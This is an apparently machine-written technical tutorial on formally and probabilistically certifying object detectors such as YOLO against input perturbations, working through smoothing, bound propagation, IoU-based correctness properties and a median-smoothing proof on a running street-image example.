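# Certifying object detectors against input perturbations

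## What a detector outputs, and why a classifier's certificate does not cover it

An object detector is a neural network, with some ordinary code around it, that finds the objects in an image. It returns a list of boxes marking where the objects are, each with a class label, such as "car", and a confidence score. Driver assistance, robotics and video surveillance rely on detectors, often running on small devices that must keep up with a live camera. An image classifier is simpler and returns one label for the whole image.

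In both kinds of model, a slight change to the pixels can change the output a great deal. *IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado et al., 2026) shows a detector that draws a nearly perfect box around an airport runway, but on a perturbed copy of the same image draws a box that barely touches the runway. Attacking a model can expose failures like this but cannot rule them out, because a better attack may succeed where the first one failed. A certificate rules them out for one input at a time. It is a proof that a stated property of the output holds for every changed version of that input in a stated set.

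Most work on certificates concerns classifiers. In *Detection as Regression*, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) presented what was to their knowledge the first certified defence for detectors. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) still described such defences as at an early stage. Following one image through the process helps show why detectors lag behind.

### From pixels to a list of boxes

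For example, a detector from the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family might receive a street photograph of 640 by 640 pixels, with a parked car on the left and a pedestrian on the right. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the YOLO family as the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry.

The network first proposes a fixed number of candidate boxes for a given image size, regardless of how many objects the image contains. *YOLO -- You only look 10647 times* (2022) takes its title from the count for YOLOv3 on a 416 by 416 image. The network uses three grids, with 13 × 13, 26 × 26 and 52 × 52 cells, and proposes three boxes per cell. At 640 by 640, the same design gives 25,200 candidates. Each candidate has a position, a width and height, a confidence score for how likely the box is to contain an object, and a probability for every class. The class with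 the highest probability becomes the label.

Nearly all of these candidates have scores close to zero. Suppose four are worth looking at (the numbers are invented, with coordinates in pixels from the top left corner):

| Candidate | Left, top, right, bottom | Confidence score | Class | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 200, 300, 300 | 0.92 | car | kept |
| B | 120, 210, 320, 310 | 0.85 | car | deleted as a duplicate of A |
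| C | 400, 180, 440, 300 | 0.27 | pedestrian | kept |
| D | 500, 220, 560, 260 | 0.20 | car | dropped for its low score |

Two filters turn the candidates into the final list. The first is a score threshold, here 0.25, which removes D. The second is non-maximum suppression (NMS), which removes duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the boxes that remain.

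NMS measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU(b, b′) = area(b ∩ b′) / area(b ∪ b′)

A and B each have an area of 20,000 square pixels. Their overlap is 180 by 90 pixels, or 16,200 square pixels, and their union is 40,000 − 16,200 = 23,800, so their IoU is 0.68. This exceeds the NMS threshold of 0.5, so NMS keeps A and removes B. C has a different class, so A does not affect it. The final list is one car and one pedestrian.

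Duplicates like B are normal. In the YOLOv3 visualizations of *YOLO -- You only look 10647 times*, usually one or two output cells, and never more than four, respond strongly to an object, and their boxes are fairly similar. Some newer detectors avoid duplicates by training the network to output a single box per object. YOLO26 can run this way, although Jocher and colleagues note that most detectors built on convolutional networks still rely on NMS.

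### Scoring a detector

To judge a detector, researchers compare its boxes with ground-truth boxes, which people have drawn by hand. *A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021) gives the usual definitions. A predicted box is a true positive if its IoU with a ground-truth box of the same class exceeds a threshold, often 0.5, and a false positive otherwise. An object that the detector fails to find is a false negative. Two ratios follow:

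precision = true positives / all predicted boxes

recall = true positives / all ground-truth boxes

If the true car box in the street image runs from (110, 200) to (310, 300), then A has an IoU of 19,000 / 21,000 = 0.90 with it and counts as correct.

Lowering the score threshold keeps more boxes, which tends to raise recall and lower precision. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off as the area under the precision-recall curve. Suppose a test set holds four cars and the detector returns five car boxes, which from highest score to lowest are right, right, wrong, right, wrong. Precision is 1 up to a recall of one half, and 3/4 at a recall of three quarters. The detector misses the fourth car, so the area is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.69.

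*A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (Terven and Cordova-Esparza, 2023) explains how benchmarks differ in computing AP. The older PASCAL VOC benchmark samples the precision-recall curve at 11 recall values. COCO, the current standard, samples it at 101 and also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so a detector must place its boxes tightly to score well. On COCO, the five sizes of YOLO26 score between 40.9 and 57.5 out of 100. Because AP is an average over a test set, a detector with a high AP can still fail completely on a slightly altered copy of any particular image.

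### What a certificate for a classifier states

A certificate starts from a perturbation set, the changed images that the proof has to cover. The image is a vector x of d numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and the change is a vector δ. The ℓ2 ball of radius ε contains every image x + δ with √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²) ≤ ε. This limits the total size of the change but not where it falls. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), a radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25 or 1,000 pixels by 8. The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε contains every image in which no number changes by more than ε.

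A certificate for the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/255 does not imply one for the ℓ2 ball of radius 1, or vice versa. The street image consists of d = 640 × 640 × 3 = 1,228,800 numbers. Changing every number by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, gives a perturbation with ℓ2 length √1,228,800 / 255 ≈ 4.3, so the new image is in the ℓ∞ ball but well outside the ℓ2 ball. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 gives an image that is in the ℓ2 ball but well outside the ℓ∞ ball.

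Other sets describe changes in the weather or the camera. A brightness set adds the same amount to every pixel, and a contrast set multiplies every pixel by the same factor. Brückner and colleagues verify detectors against both, and against motion blur. These sets extend far from the original image but have few parameters. Brightening the street image by 0.1 moves it an ℓ2 distance of about 111, far beyond the radii of 0.5 to 3 that Cohen and colleagues report for photographs, yet the brightness set has only one parameter. A proof about brightness therefore gives no protection against even very faint pixel noise.

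Given such a set, a classifier's certificate guarantees that the top label is the same for every image in it, so the margin between the top label's score and the runner-up's stays above zero. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the certificate does not guarantee the label is correct. A classifier that gives every image the same label would earn a certificate everywhere and be wrong most of the time. They add that the usual ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sets are unlikely to cover a rotated or shifted image. A missing certificate does not show that the label is unstable, since many methods are conservative and sometimes fail to certify a stable label.

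### Two ways to get one

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier g from the original classifier f. To classify x, it adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every number in the image, runs f on the noisy copy, repeats this many times and returns the most frequent label. Suppose f gives the top label with probability at least p_A, and any other label with probability at most p_B. Cohen and colleagues prove that g then returns the same label for every image within ℓ2 distance

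R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. With only two labels this becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The proof uses the fact that moving the image by δ also moves the distribution of its noisy copies by δ, so the old and new distributions overlap heavily when δ is small. The worst-case f has a flat boundary between its labels, perpendicular to δ. For that f, the probability of the top label falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The argument doesn't depend on the network's internals, so it works for a network of any size.

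Most of the computation goes into estimating p_A. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. This left at most a 0.1% chance that the stated radius was wrong. Even when all 100,000 copies get the same label, the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. Their smoothed classifier labelled 67% of ImageNet test images correctly, and 49% were both correctly labelled and certified at radius 0.5.

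Bound propagation works on the original network. It replaces each input number with a range and pushes the ranges through the network layer by layer, so that each new range contains every value a neuron could take. If the final range for the margin lies above zero, the label cannot change. But the ranges tend to grow too wide. For example, suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and margin m = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each neuron has the range [0, 1], so the range for m is [−0.5, 1.5] and the proof fails. One of the two neurons is always zero, so m never actually drops below 0.5, but bound propagation misses this because it tracks each neuron's range separately.

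Branch-and-bound fixes this by splitting the problem into cases. If the first neuron is active, x lies in [0, 1] and h₂ is zero. If it is inactive, x lies in [−1, 0] and h₁ is zero. In both cases m is at least 0.5, which completes the proof. In general, as *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) explains, the verifier keeps splitting until the lower bound is above zero in every case or it finds a counterexample. A network with N ReLUs can have up to 2^N cases. As *Learning to Split* (2025) describes, verifiers usually reduce this number by using the bounds to find neurons that are always active or always inactive, since those need no split.

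Most modern verifiers combine the two steps, according to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that one of these verifiers, α,β-CROWN, won the 2026 round of the field's annual competition. α,β-CROWN uses linear functions instead of plain ranges, which preserves some of the links between neurons.

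Size is the main limit. The competition's regular track includes image classifiers that take 3,072 or 9,408 input numbers, while the street image has 1.2 million. *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reports that even basic bound propagation may need more than 5,000 GB of memory for a YOLO network at that resolution. Brückner and colleagues were able to analyze a small YOLOv3 variant with 8.7 million parameters, on images of 128 by 128 pixels.

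### What breaks when the output is a list

More memory would not be enough to carry these methods over to detectors, because both assume an output of a particular shape.

Smoothing combines outputs across noisy copies, so it has to match them up. This is trivial for a classifier, which outputs one label per copy, but a detector outputs a list that varies in length and has no fixed order. One noisy copy of the street image might yield a car and then a pedestrian, the next a pedestrian and then a car, and a third only the car. Averaging the first entries would blend a car with a pedestrian. A majority vote over whole lists also fails, because hardly any two copies produce exactly the same coordinates.

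Suppose someone solves the matching problem and follows a single number, the left edge of the car. The obvious approach is to average it over the noisy copies. Chiang and colleagues show why this gives weak guarantees. If the edge always lies between l and u and its average is g, the guaranteed range after a perturbation δ runs between the two values of

l + (u − l) · Φ(Φ⁻¹((g − l)/(u − l)) ± ‖δ‖/σ)

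Put in l = 0, u = 640, g = 100 and a perturbation as long as σ. The guaranteed range runs from about 14 to about 317 pixels, which is useless for locating a car. It would be just as wide if every noisy copy had placed the edge within a pixel of 100, because the formula uses only the average and the two extremes. Many networks put no limit on their raw coordinates at all, and then the formula gives no bound. Classifiers escape this because their probabilities always lie between 0 and 1. (Chiang and colleagues' answer is median smoothing, which takes the median of the noisy outputs in place of the mean.)

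Coordinates cause a different problem for bound propagation because, unlike class scores, they have no runner-up to compare against. A box nearly always moves by some fraction of a pixel when the input is perturbed, so almost no detector can satisfy the property "the output does not change" for almost any perturbation. Someone has to decide how much movement is acceptable, for example by requiring an IoU of at least 0.5 with the ground-truth box. The verifier then has to bound the IoU as well as the network's outputs.

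The two filters make certification harder because they can turn a small change in score into a sudden change in output. In the street image, the pedestrian has a score of 0.27 against a threshold of 0.25, so a perturbation that lowers the score by 0.03 removes the pedestrian. The car's scores are well above the threshold, but if A's score fell from 0.92 to 0.84 while B's stayed at 0.85, NMS would keep B and delete A. The reported left edge would jump by 20 pixels although neither candidate had moved. A verifier that works with ranges has to allow for every such swap. Brückner and colleagues give the example of one box with a score between 0.5 and 0.9 and another with a score between 0.7 and 0.8. Either could have the higher score, so the proof has to hold for both cases. Detectors without NMS do not delete overlapping boxes, but a score threshold still makes their output jump.

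Finally, one image can hold many objects. A classifier's certificate gives a single result per image, but a perturbation of a busy street scene may leave eleven cars detected and erase the twelfth. It may also produce a box where there is no object, an error that a model returning exactly one label cannot make. Lébé and colleagues describe attacks that make objects vanish, fabricate them or mislabel them, and a proof against one kind of attack may not cover the others. The objects also interact, since NMS can delete the box of a car parked close behind another. When proofs rely on sampling, the probability that at least one fails can grow with the number of objects. If twelve certificates each fail with probability 0.1%, that probability could be as high as 1.2%.

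### Every perturbation, or most of them

Because of these difficulties, some researchers settle for a weaker, probabilistic guarantee, which covers a stated share of perturbations drawn at random from the perturbation set instead of every image in it. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) interprets that share as how often the output would stay the same if one kept drawing perturbations forever. Liu and colleagues estimate it by sampling, so they report both the share of perturbations that may break the property and their confidence in that figure. For example, if a detector finds the car in all of 1,000 randomly perturbed images, one can say with 99.9% confidence that at most about 0.7% of such perturbations would hide it.

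The difference matters most when there is an attacker. Suppose the detector loses the car once the image moves a distance of 0.1 in one particular direction. An attacker who knows this direction needs a perturbation of length 0.1. A random perturbation of length 1 is spread over 1.2 million directions and typically moves the image only about 0.0009 in that direction, so sampling would practically never reveal the failure. For sensor noise, which is not targeted, the probabilistic guarantee may be enough, provided that the random perturbations resemble the real noise.

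Randomized smoothing also draws random samples, but it gives a worst-case guarantee that covers every perturbation within the radius. The 0.1% chance of error comes only from estimating p_A by sampling. However, the guarantee applies to the smoothed model and does not make the original more robust, as Liu and colleagues stress when they compare smoothing with their own method, which tests the original detector. To get the guarantee, a vehicle has to run the smoothed detector, which processes many noisy copies of every camera frame. YOLO26 takes between 1.7 and 11.8 milliseconds per image on the graphics processor that Jocher and colleagues used. One hundred copies, run one after another, would take between 0.17 and 1.2 seconds, while a camera at 30 frames per second delivers a new image every 0.033 seconds. Running the copies in parallel is faster but requires more hardware in the vehicle.

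## Choosing the property: which detection error is to be excluded

Anyone certifying a detector must first decide which error to exclude. In the street image, the detector could miss the pedestrian, draw the box in the wrong place, call the pedestrian a cyclist, or report a cyclist on an empty stretch of road. Even for a single error, properties that sound alike in English can give different guarantees.

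### The errors as formulas

*TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) sorts a detector's mistakes into six types by comparing its boxes with the ground truth. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) applies the same types to the boxes that remain after NMS. The types were meant to explain a low AP on ordinary images, but each becomes a property to prove if one requires that the error does not occur on any image in a perturbation set.

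Let S be the perturbation set, D(x′) the final list of boxes for an image x′, and G the set of ground-truth boxes. A box b matches an object g if it has the same class as g and IoU(b, g) ≥ τ, for a chosen threshold τ. Let same(b) be the highest IoU between b and any ground-truth box of the same class, and other(b) the highest IoU between b and any ground-truth box of a different class.

| Error | What must hold for every x′ in S to exclude it |
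|---|---|
| Missed object | for every g in G, some b in D(x′) matches g |
| Location error | no b in D(x′) has 0.1 ≤ same(b) < τ |
| Label error | no b in D(x′) has same(b) < τ ≤ other(b) |
| False detection | no b in D(x′) has both same(b) < 0.1 and other(b) < 0.1 |
| Duplicate box | no two boxes in D(x′) match the same g |

TIDE's remaining error type is a box with both the wrong class and a poor position. TIDE also defines missed objects more narrowly, leaving out those that a misplaced or mislabelled box already accounts for. In the table, any object without a matching box counts as missed, as in the property that Liu and colleagues verify.

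Only the property in the first row requires the detector to find anything, so a detector that always returned an empty list would satisfy the other four on every image. A detector that returned every possible box with every possible label would never miss an object. A certificate for one property therefore means little unless another check, such as a second property or the detector's AP on clean images, rules out these trivial solutions.

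### What attackers aim for

*TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines vanishing, fabrication and mislabelling attacks by the output the attacker wants. In a vanishing attack, the attacker wants an empty list of detections; in a fabrication attack, a large number of false boxes; and in a mislabelling attack, the list that the detector returns on the clean image, but with a wrong class on every box. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) stresses that mislabelling leaves the boxes in place.

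A proof that no object goes missing rules out vanishing attacks. If matching also requires the correct class, the proof rules out mislabelling attacks that replace the right label. An attack could still add a wrong label, though. NMS only compares boxes of the same class, so a correct pedestrian box and a wrong cyclist box can both survive on the same person. Ruling out fabrication requires the false-detection property, and sometimes the label, location and duplicate properties as well, since the extra boxes may land on or near real objects.

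None of the three names covers a box that is only shifted away from its object. Lébé and colleagues test for this error with a separate attack on the localization loss, the part of the training objective that penalizes badly placed boxes.

The definition of a successful attack can also be a poor basis for choosing the property to certify. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) mentions work in which a vanishing attack succeeds only if it suppresses every box in the image. Proving that no such attack exists guarantees only that at least one box remains. In the street image, that box could be the parked car's, and the detector could still miss the pedestrian.

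### One image, three outputs

Take the street image again, and suppose the pedestrian's true box runs from (404, 180) to (444, 300). On the clean image the detector places it 4 pixels too far left, which gives an IoU of 36/44 = 0.82. The car's box has an IoU of 0.90 and stays where it is throughout. Now suppose that three perturbed copies of the image produce these outputs:

- The pedestrian's box shifts 14 pixels to the right of its clean position. Its IoU with the true box is 30/50 = 0.60, and its IoU with the clean box is 26/54 = 0.48.
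- The pedestrian's box disappears.
- Both boxes stay in place, but a cyclist appears on an empty part of the road.

| Property | Box shifted | Pedestrian lost | Extra cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed object, τ = 0.5 | holds | violated | holds |
| No missed object, τ = 0.7 | violated | violated | holds |
| No location error, τ = 0.7 | violated | holds | holds |
| No label error, τ = 0.5 | holds | holds | holds |
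| No false detection | holds | holds | violated |
| No duplicate box, τ = 0.5 | holds | holds | holds |
| Exactly one box per object, and it matches, τ = 0.5 | holds | violated | violated |
| Every clean box keeps a counterpart with IoU ≥ 0.5 | violated | violated | holds |
| At least one object keeps a matching box, τ = 0.5 | holds | holds | holds |

If the perturbation set contains all three copies, the detector can be certified only for the properties that hold in all three columns: no label errors, no duplicates, and at least one object found. Calling the detector "certified" on this image could refer to any of these, even though one perturbation makes it miss the pedestrian.

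Losing the pedestrian also does not count as a location error, since no misplaced box remains. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* counts missed objects separately for the same reason. It estimates an error probability for each predicted box, and a missed object has no box.

### Small changes of wording

The most common choice is between "some final box matches the object" and "the detector returns exactly one box, and it matches". Liu and colleagues prove the first, which allows any number of extra boxes. Brückner and colleagues use the second to define correctness for images with a single object. Chiang and colleagues also have to account for extra boxes, because they want a lower bound on precision under attack. They divide the number of boxes that are certain to be correct by the largest number of boxes that any perturbation could produce.

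The order of the quantifiers also matters. "For every perturbed image, some box matches the car" is weaker than "one particular candidate box survives and matches the car on every perturbed image". In the street image, candidates A and B both fit the car well, with IoUs of 0.90 and 0.75. If NMS keeps only A under some perturbations and only B under others, the detector always finds the car, but neither candidate is always in the output. Naming a candidate in advance can make a proof easier because the verifier has fewer boxes to follow, but the proof can then fail on a detector that is safe.

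It also matters whether the property concerns the candidates or the final list. Suppose a second pedestrian candidate lies 12 pixels to the left of the good one and has a higher score. The two have an IoU of 28/52 = 0.54, so NMS deletes the good box. The remaining box has an IoU of only 24/56 = 0.43 with the true box, so the detector misses the pedestrian even though a matching candidate existed. Proving that a good candidate exists before NMS therefore does not guarantee that one appears in the output. However, a proof that no bad candidate passes the score threshold also holds for the output, because NMS only deletes boxes.

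The perturbed output can be compared with either the ground truth or the detector's output on the clean image. Ground truth is available only for annotated images, while the clean output is always available. However, a certificate that refers to the clean output guarantees only stability, like a certificate for a classifier. It doesn't cover a pedestrian the detector missed on the clean image, and a stable output will still include a cyclist the detector reported who isn't there.

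One can convert between the two on an annotated image, because 1 − IoU behaves like a distance. The distance from the perturbed box to the true box is at most the distance from the perturbed box to the clean box plus the distance from the clean box to the true box:

IoU(perturbed, true) ≥ IoU(perturbed, clean) + IoU(clean, true) − 1

For the pedestrian, the clean box has an IoU of 0.82 with the true box. To guarantee an IoU of 0.5 with the true box, the perturbed box must have an IoU of at least 0.68 with the clean one.

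The same inequality gives a condition under which NMS removes all duplicates. Two boxes that both match an object at threshold τ have an IoU of at least 2τ − 1 with each other. If τ is above 0.75, this bound exceeds 0.5, so NMS with a threshold of 0.5 never keeps both. At τ = 0.7 the bound is only 0.4, so NMS may keep both, and a proof has to exclude duplicates separately.

Finally, a certificate can cover one object in an image or all of them. *DetectorGuard* (2021), a defence against patches that hide objects, reports certified recall, the percentage of ground-truth objects that have a guarantee. An object counts only if the detector also finds it in the clean image. Certified recall does not determine the share of images in which every object has a guarantee. If every image holds ten objects and 90% of objects have a guarantee, that share could be anything from 0% to 90%.

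Guarantees for single objects can also hold when the detector miscounts. If two pedestrians stand side by side, each with a true box 40 pixels wide, a detector might draw one box 80 pixels wide around both. This box has an IoU of 0.5 with each true box, so at τ = 0.5 each pedestrian has a matching box, although the detector has reported only one person. Benchmarks avoid this by matching each box to at most one object. A property for a whole image needs a similar rule. For example, *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection*, by Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2024), requires at least as many boxes as objects.

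### How much overlap is enough

The usual IoU threshold of 0.5 is a benchmark convention, and Chiang and colleagues use it for their certificates because it is common on COCO. If a correct box is shifted sideways by a fraction s of its width, its IoU with the true box becomes (1 − s)/(1 + s). A threshold of 0.5 therefore allows a shift of up to a third of the width, and a threshold of 0.7 allows about 18%. For the pedestrian, who is 40 pixels wide, the limits are about 13 pixels at 0.5 and 7 pixels at 0.7. For a distant pedestrian 8 pixels wide, they are less than 3 pixels and less than 2 pixels.

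The detector's error on the clean image uses up part of this margin. The pedestrian's box is already 4 pixels too far left, so it can move only another 9 pixels in that direction at a threshold of 0.5, and 3 at 0.7. The property cannot hold at a threshold above 0.82, because the clean image is in the perturbation set and already violates it.

*Sensitivity of Average Precision to Bounding Box Perturbations* (2022) measured how much small box errors lower scores under strict thresholds. When ground-truth boxes were enlarged or shrunk by one pixel and scored as predictions, AP averaged over classes fell by about 10%, and by about 20% for small objects. With a real model's boxes, it fell by about 4% and 8%. A certificate at a high threshold may therefore fail because of box movements that make no practical difference.

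The right threshold depends on what the boxes are for. Bolya and colleagues contrast tumour detection, where a doctor can correct the position by hand, with robotic grasping, where a slight misplacement can make the robot fumble. In *ObjectSeeker*, Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), who also defend against patches that hide objects, go further and by default use a different measure, the share of the object that the box covers:

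coverage(b, g) = area(b ∩ g) / area(g)

Their default property requires the right class and a coverage above zero, so a correctly classified box satisfies it if it overlaps the object at all. They consider this adequate for counting objects or recognizing traffic signs, but suggest a stricter threshold for a robot that has to steer around large obstacles.

On KITTI, a collection of driving images, one version of Xiang and colleagues' defence reached a certified recall above 80% for patches far from the object, with recall on clean images set at 80%. Certified recall appears higher than clean recall only because clean recall requires an IoU of 0.5 and this certificate does not. When they required the same IoU in the certificate, on the PASCAL VOC images, certified recall was 48.3% at a clean recall of 80%, again for patches far from the object.

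Coverage alone is also easy to satisfy with a box around the entire image, which fully covers every object but doesn't show where any of them are. Xiang and colleagues point out that a defence could exploit this by returning such a box for every class whenever it suspects an attack. An IoU threshold prevents this, since an image-sized box has a low IoU with any object much smaller than the image.

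### Which part of the object is missing

IoU has the opposite weakness because it penalizes a box equally for leaving out part of the object and for including some empty road. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) explains why this matters for a vehicle that treats everything outside the boxes as free space. A box that covers only the left 60% of the pedestrian has an IoU of 0.60 and passes at a threshold of 0.5, but the vehicle may drive into the 16 pixels it leaves out. A box that is 90 pixels wide and contains the whole pedestrian has an IoU of 40/90 = 0.44 and fails, yet a vehicle that stays out of the box can't hit the pedestrian. Cheng and colleagues therefore call a detection safe only if the predicted box contains the labelled one. By this standard, even the clean output in the street image is unsafe, since it leaves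 out 4 pixels on the right.

IoU also does not account for which parts of an object are closest to the vehicle. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows two predictions for a truck ahead that have equal IoU, but one places the truck too far away and leaves uncovered the near end, which the vehicle would hit. *EC-IoU* (2024) addresses this by modifying IoU to give more weight to the parts of the object closest to the vehicle.

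Some evidence suggests that these distinctions affect driving. Liao and colleagues compared detection scores with collision rates in simulated driving. The correlation was 0.70 for AP averaged over classes and 0.81 for the standard score of nuScenes, a driving benchmark. It rose to 0.93 when they combined the nuScenes score with a measure of whether boxes cover the object and do not place it too far away.

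An IoU of at least τ guarantees that the predicted box covers at least a share τ of the object, because the union of the two boxes is at least as large as the object. To cover the rest, the detector can enlarge its boxes. *Unaligned but Safe* (Schuster, Seferis and colleagues, 2022) proves how much enlargement is necessary when the IoU always exceeds a given threshold.

The worst case for the width is a box of the right height that starts at one edge of the object and covers a share τ of its width. The centre of this box lies τ/2 of the object's width from that edge and 1 − τ/2 from the other. The box therefore reaches the far edge when stretched about its centre by a factor of (1 − τ/2)/(τ/2) = 2/τ − 1, and the same reasoning applies to the height. At a threshold of 0.7 the factor is about 1.9. At 0.5 it is 3, so a vehicle relying on this guarantee alone would have to triple the width and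 height of every box and treat much of a clear road as blocked. Schuster and colleagues show that a smaller factor is enough if the vehicle's motion planner already keeps a fixed distance from every box.

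## Bounding one box coordinate by median smoothing

Certifying a box's location requires bounding how far each of its edges can move. Chiang and colleagues treat each coordinate separately, as a function f that takes an image x and returns one number. Suppose the street image contains another car, with its left edge at pixel 320, halfway across the image. Suppose also that every noisy copy of the image yields exactly one value for this edge, which in practice requires sorting and matching the boxes.

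The examples below use Chiang and colleagues' settings: noise of standard deviation σ = 0.25, a radius of ε = 0.36 and 2,000 noisy copies per image. In the street image, a perturbation of length 0.36 can change one colour value of one pixel by 92 of the 255 levels, or every value by less than a tenth of a level. The noise is far larger, typically 277 in length. The detector therefore has to work on very noisy images to get a guarantee against very small changes.

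### What the mean guarantees

Mean smoothing replaces f(x) with g(x) = E[f(x + G)], the average output over Gaussian noise G. The bound on g uses a property of functions with values between 0 and 1. If w is such a function and q(x) is its average over noisy copies of x, then moving x by δ changes Φ⁻¹(q(x)) by at most ‖δ‖/σ. This means that Φ⁻¹(q(x)) is Lipschitz in x, with constant 1/σ.

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) proves this from the rate at which q changes as the image moves in a direction u of length 1. With noise of standard deviation σ, that rate is

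E[w(x + G) · (G·u)] / σ²

where G·u is how far the noise reaches in direction u. Suppose we fix the average q and ask which w makes the rate as large as possible. The best choice is to set w to 1 where G·u is largest and to 0 everywhere else, with the boundary placed so that the average is still q. Any other w has some weight at a lower value of G·u that it could move to a higher one, which would raise the rate. For the best w, the rate equals φ(Φ⁻¹(q))/σ, where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at q is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(q)). Multiplying the two leaves 1/σ, so Φ⁻¹(q) can't change faster than that. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) reaches the same result by a different route, comparing w directly with functions that have a flat boundary.

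Subtracting l from a coordinate between l and u, then dividing by u − l, rescales it to a number between 0 and 1. Applying the speed limit and then undoing the rescaling gives the first section's formula for the guaranteed range of an averaged coordinate.

For the car, l = 0, u = 640 and g(x) = 320, so the rescaled mean is 1/2 and Φ⁻¹(1/2) = 0. A perturbation within the radius can move this value by at most ε/σ = 0.36/0.25 = 1.44 in either direction. The lower limit is therefore 640 · Φ(−1.44) = 640 × 0.0749 ≈ 48 and the upper limit is 640 × 0.9251 ≈ 592, an interval that covers 85% of the image's width.

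This is the best possible bound given only the mean and the range. A function that returns 0 on one side of a flat boundary through x and 640 on the other has a mean of 320 at x. If the image moves 0.36 perpendicular to the boundary, toward the 640 side, 92.5% of the noisy copies land on that side and the mean rises to 592. No sensible detector behaves like this, but knowing that the mean is 320 is not enough to rule it out.

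The bound also depends on the box's position. Chiang and colleagues point out that it is loosest in the middle of the range and tightest near the ends, so an attacker would do best to target objects in the middle of the image. But the bound is weak even near the border, where an edge with a mean of 10 pixels could still move anywhere from 0 to 152.

Estimating the mean from samples adds further uncertainty. *CROP* (2021), which certifies the total reward of game-playing agents, bounds the sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, which also depends on the full range. With 2,000 samples and a 0.001% chance of error, the inequality allows the true mean of the car's edge to be up to about 34 pixels below the sample average.

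### Percentiles instead of the mean

Median smoothing is a special case of percentile smoothing, which returns the value below which a chosen share p of the noisy outputs fall. The median is the case p = 0.5. Chiang and colleagues define it in two forms:

lower form: h̲ₚ(x) = sup{y : P[f(x + G) ≤ y] ≤ p}

upper form: h̄ₚ(x) = inf{y : P[f(x + G) ≤ y] ≥ p}

Here sup and inf are the least upper bound and the greatest lower bound of a set. The two forms agree if the outputs vary continuously, with no gaps, but can differ when the outputs jump between separate values. In the earlier example of the parked car, candidates A and B have left edges at 100 and 120. If exactly half of the noisy copies keep A and half keep B, then half the outputs are at or below y for every y from 100 up to, but not including, 120. At p = 0.5, the lower form therefore gives 120 and the upper form gives 100. Each form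 is named for the side of the certificate on which it appears, so the lower form can be the larger number, as it is here.

The choice of sup and inf over maximum and minimum also matters. The first version of the paper by Chiang and colleagues used a maximum, and a conference reviewer noticed that this fails for a function that always returns 0. For p below 1, the set in the lower form then consists of all negative numbers, so it has no maximum, but its sup is 0, the correct value.

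Both forms return a value the detector could output. In the example with A and B, the median is 100 or 120, while the mean is 110, which is not an edge of either box.

### The lemma and its proof

The central result concerns the p-th percentile at a perturbed image. Define two shifted shares:

p̲ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) and p̄ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ)

Then, for every perturbation δ shorter than ε,

h̲ at share p̲, on the clean image ≤ hₚ(x + δ) ≤ h̄ at share p̄, on the clean image

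where hₚ can be either form. Both limits come from the clean image alone, so nobody has to search for the worst perturbation.

The proof replaces the coordinate with a variable w that is 1 if the edge is at or to the left of some fixed pixel y and 0 otherwise. The average of w over the noise, q(x) = P[f(x + G) ≤ y], lies between 0 and 1 whatever the range of f, so the speed limit applies to it.

For the upper limit:

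1. Let U be the upper form at share p̄ on the clean image. By definition, at least a share p̄ of the noisy outputs are at or below U.
2. Set y = U and move the image by δ. The speed limit gives Φ⁻¹(q(x + δ)) ≥ Φ⁻¹(p̄) − ‖δ‖/σ.
3. Since δ is shorter than ε, the right-hand side is greater than Φ⁻¹(p̄) − ε/σ, which equals Φ⁻¹(p) by the definition of p̄.
4. More than a share p of the outputs at the perturbed image are therefore at or below U, so the p-th percentile there cannot exceed U.

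For the lower limit:

1. Let L be the lower form at share p̲ on the clean image, and pick any y below L. At most a share p̲ of the clean image's noisy outputs are at or below y.
2. After the move, Φ⁻¹(q(x + δ)) ≤ Φ⁻¹(p̲) + ‖δ‖/σ, which is less than Φ⁻¹(p).
3. Fewer than a share p of the outputs are now at or below y, so the p-th percentile is at least y.
4. This is true for every y below L, so the percentile is at least L.

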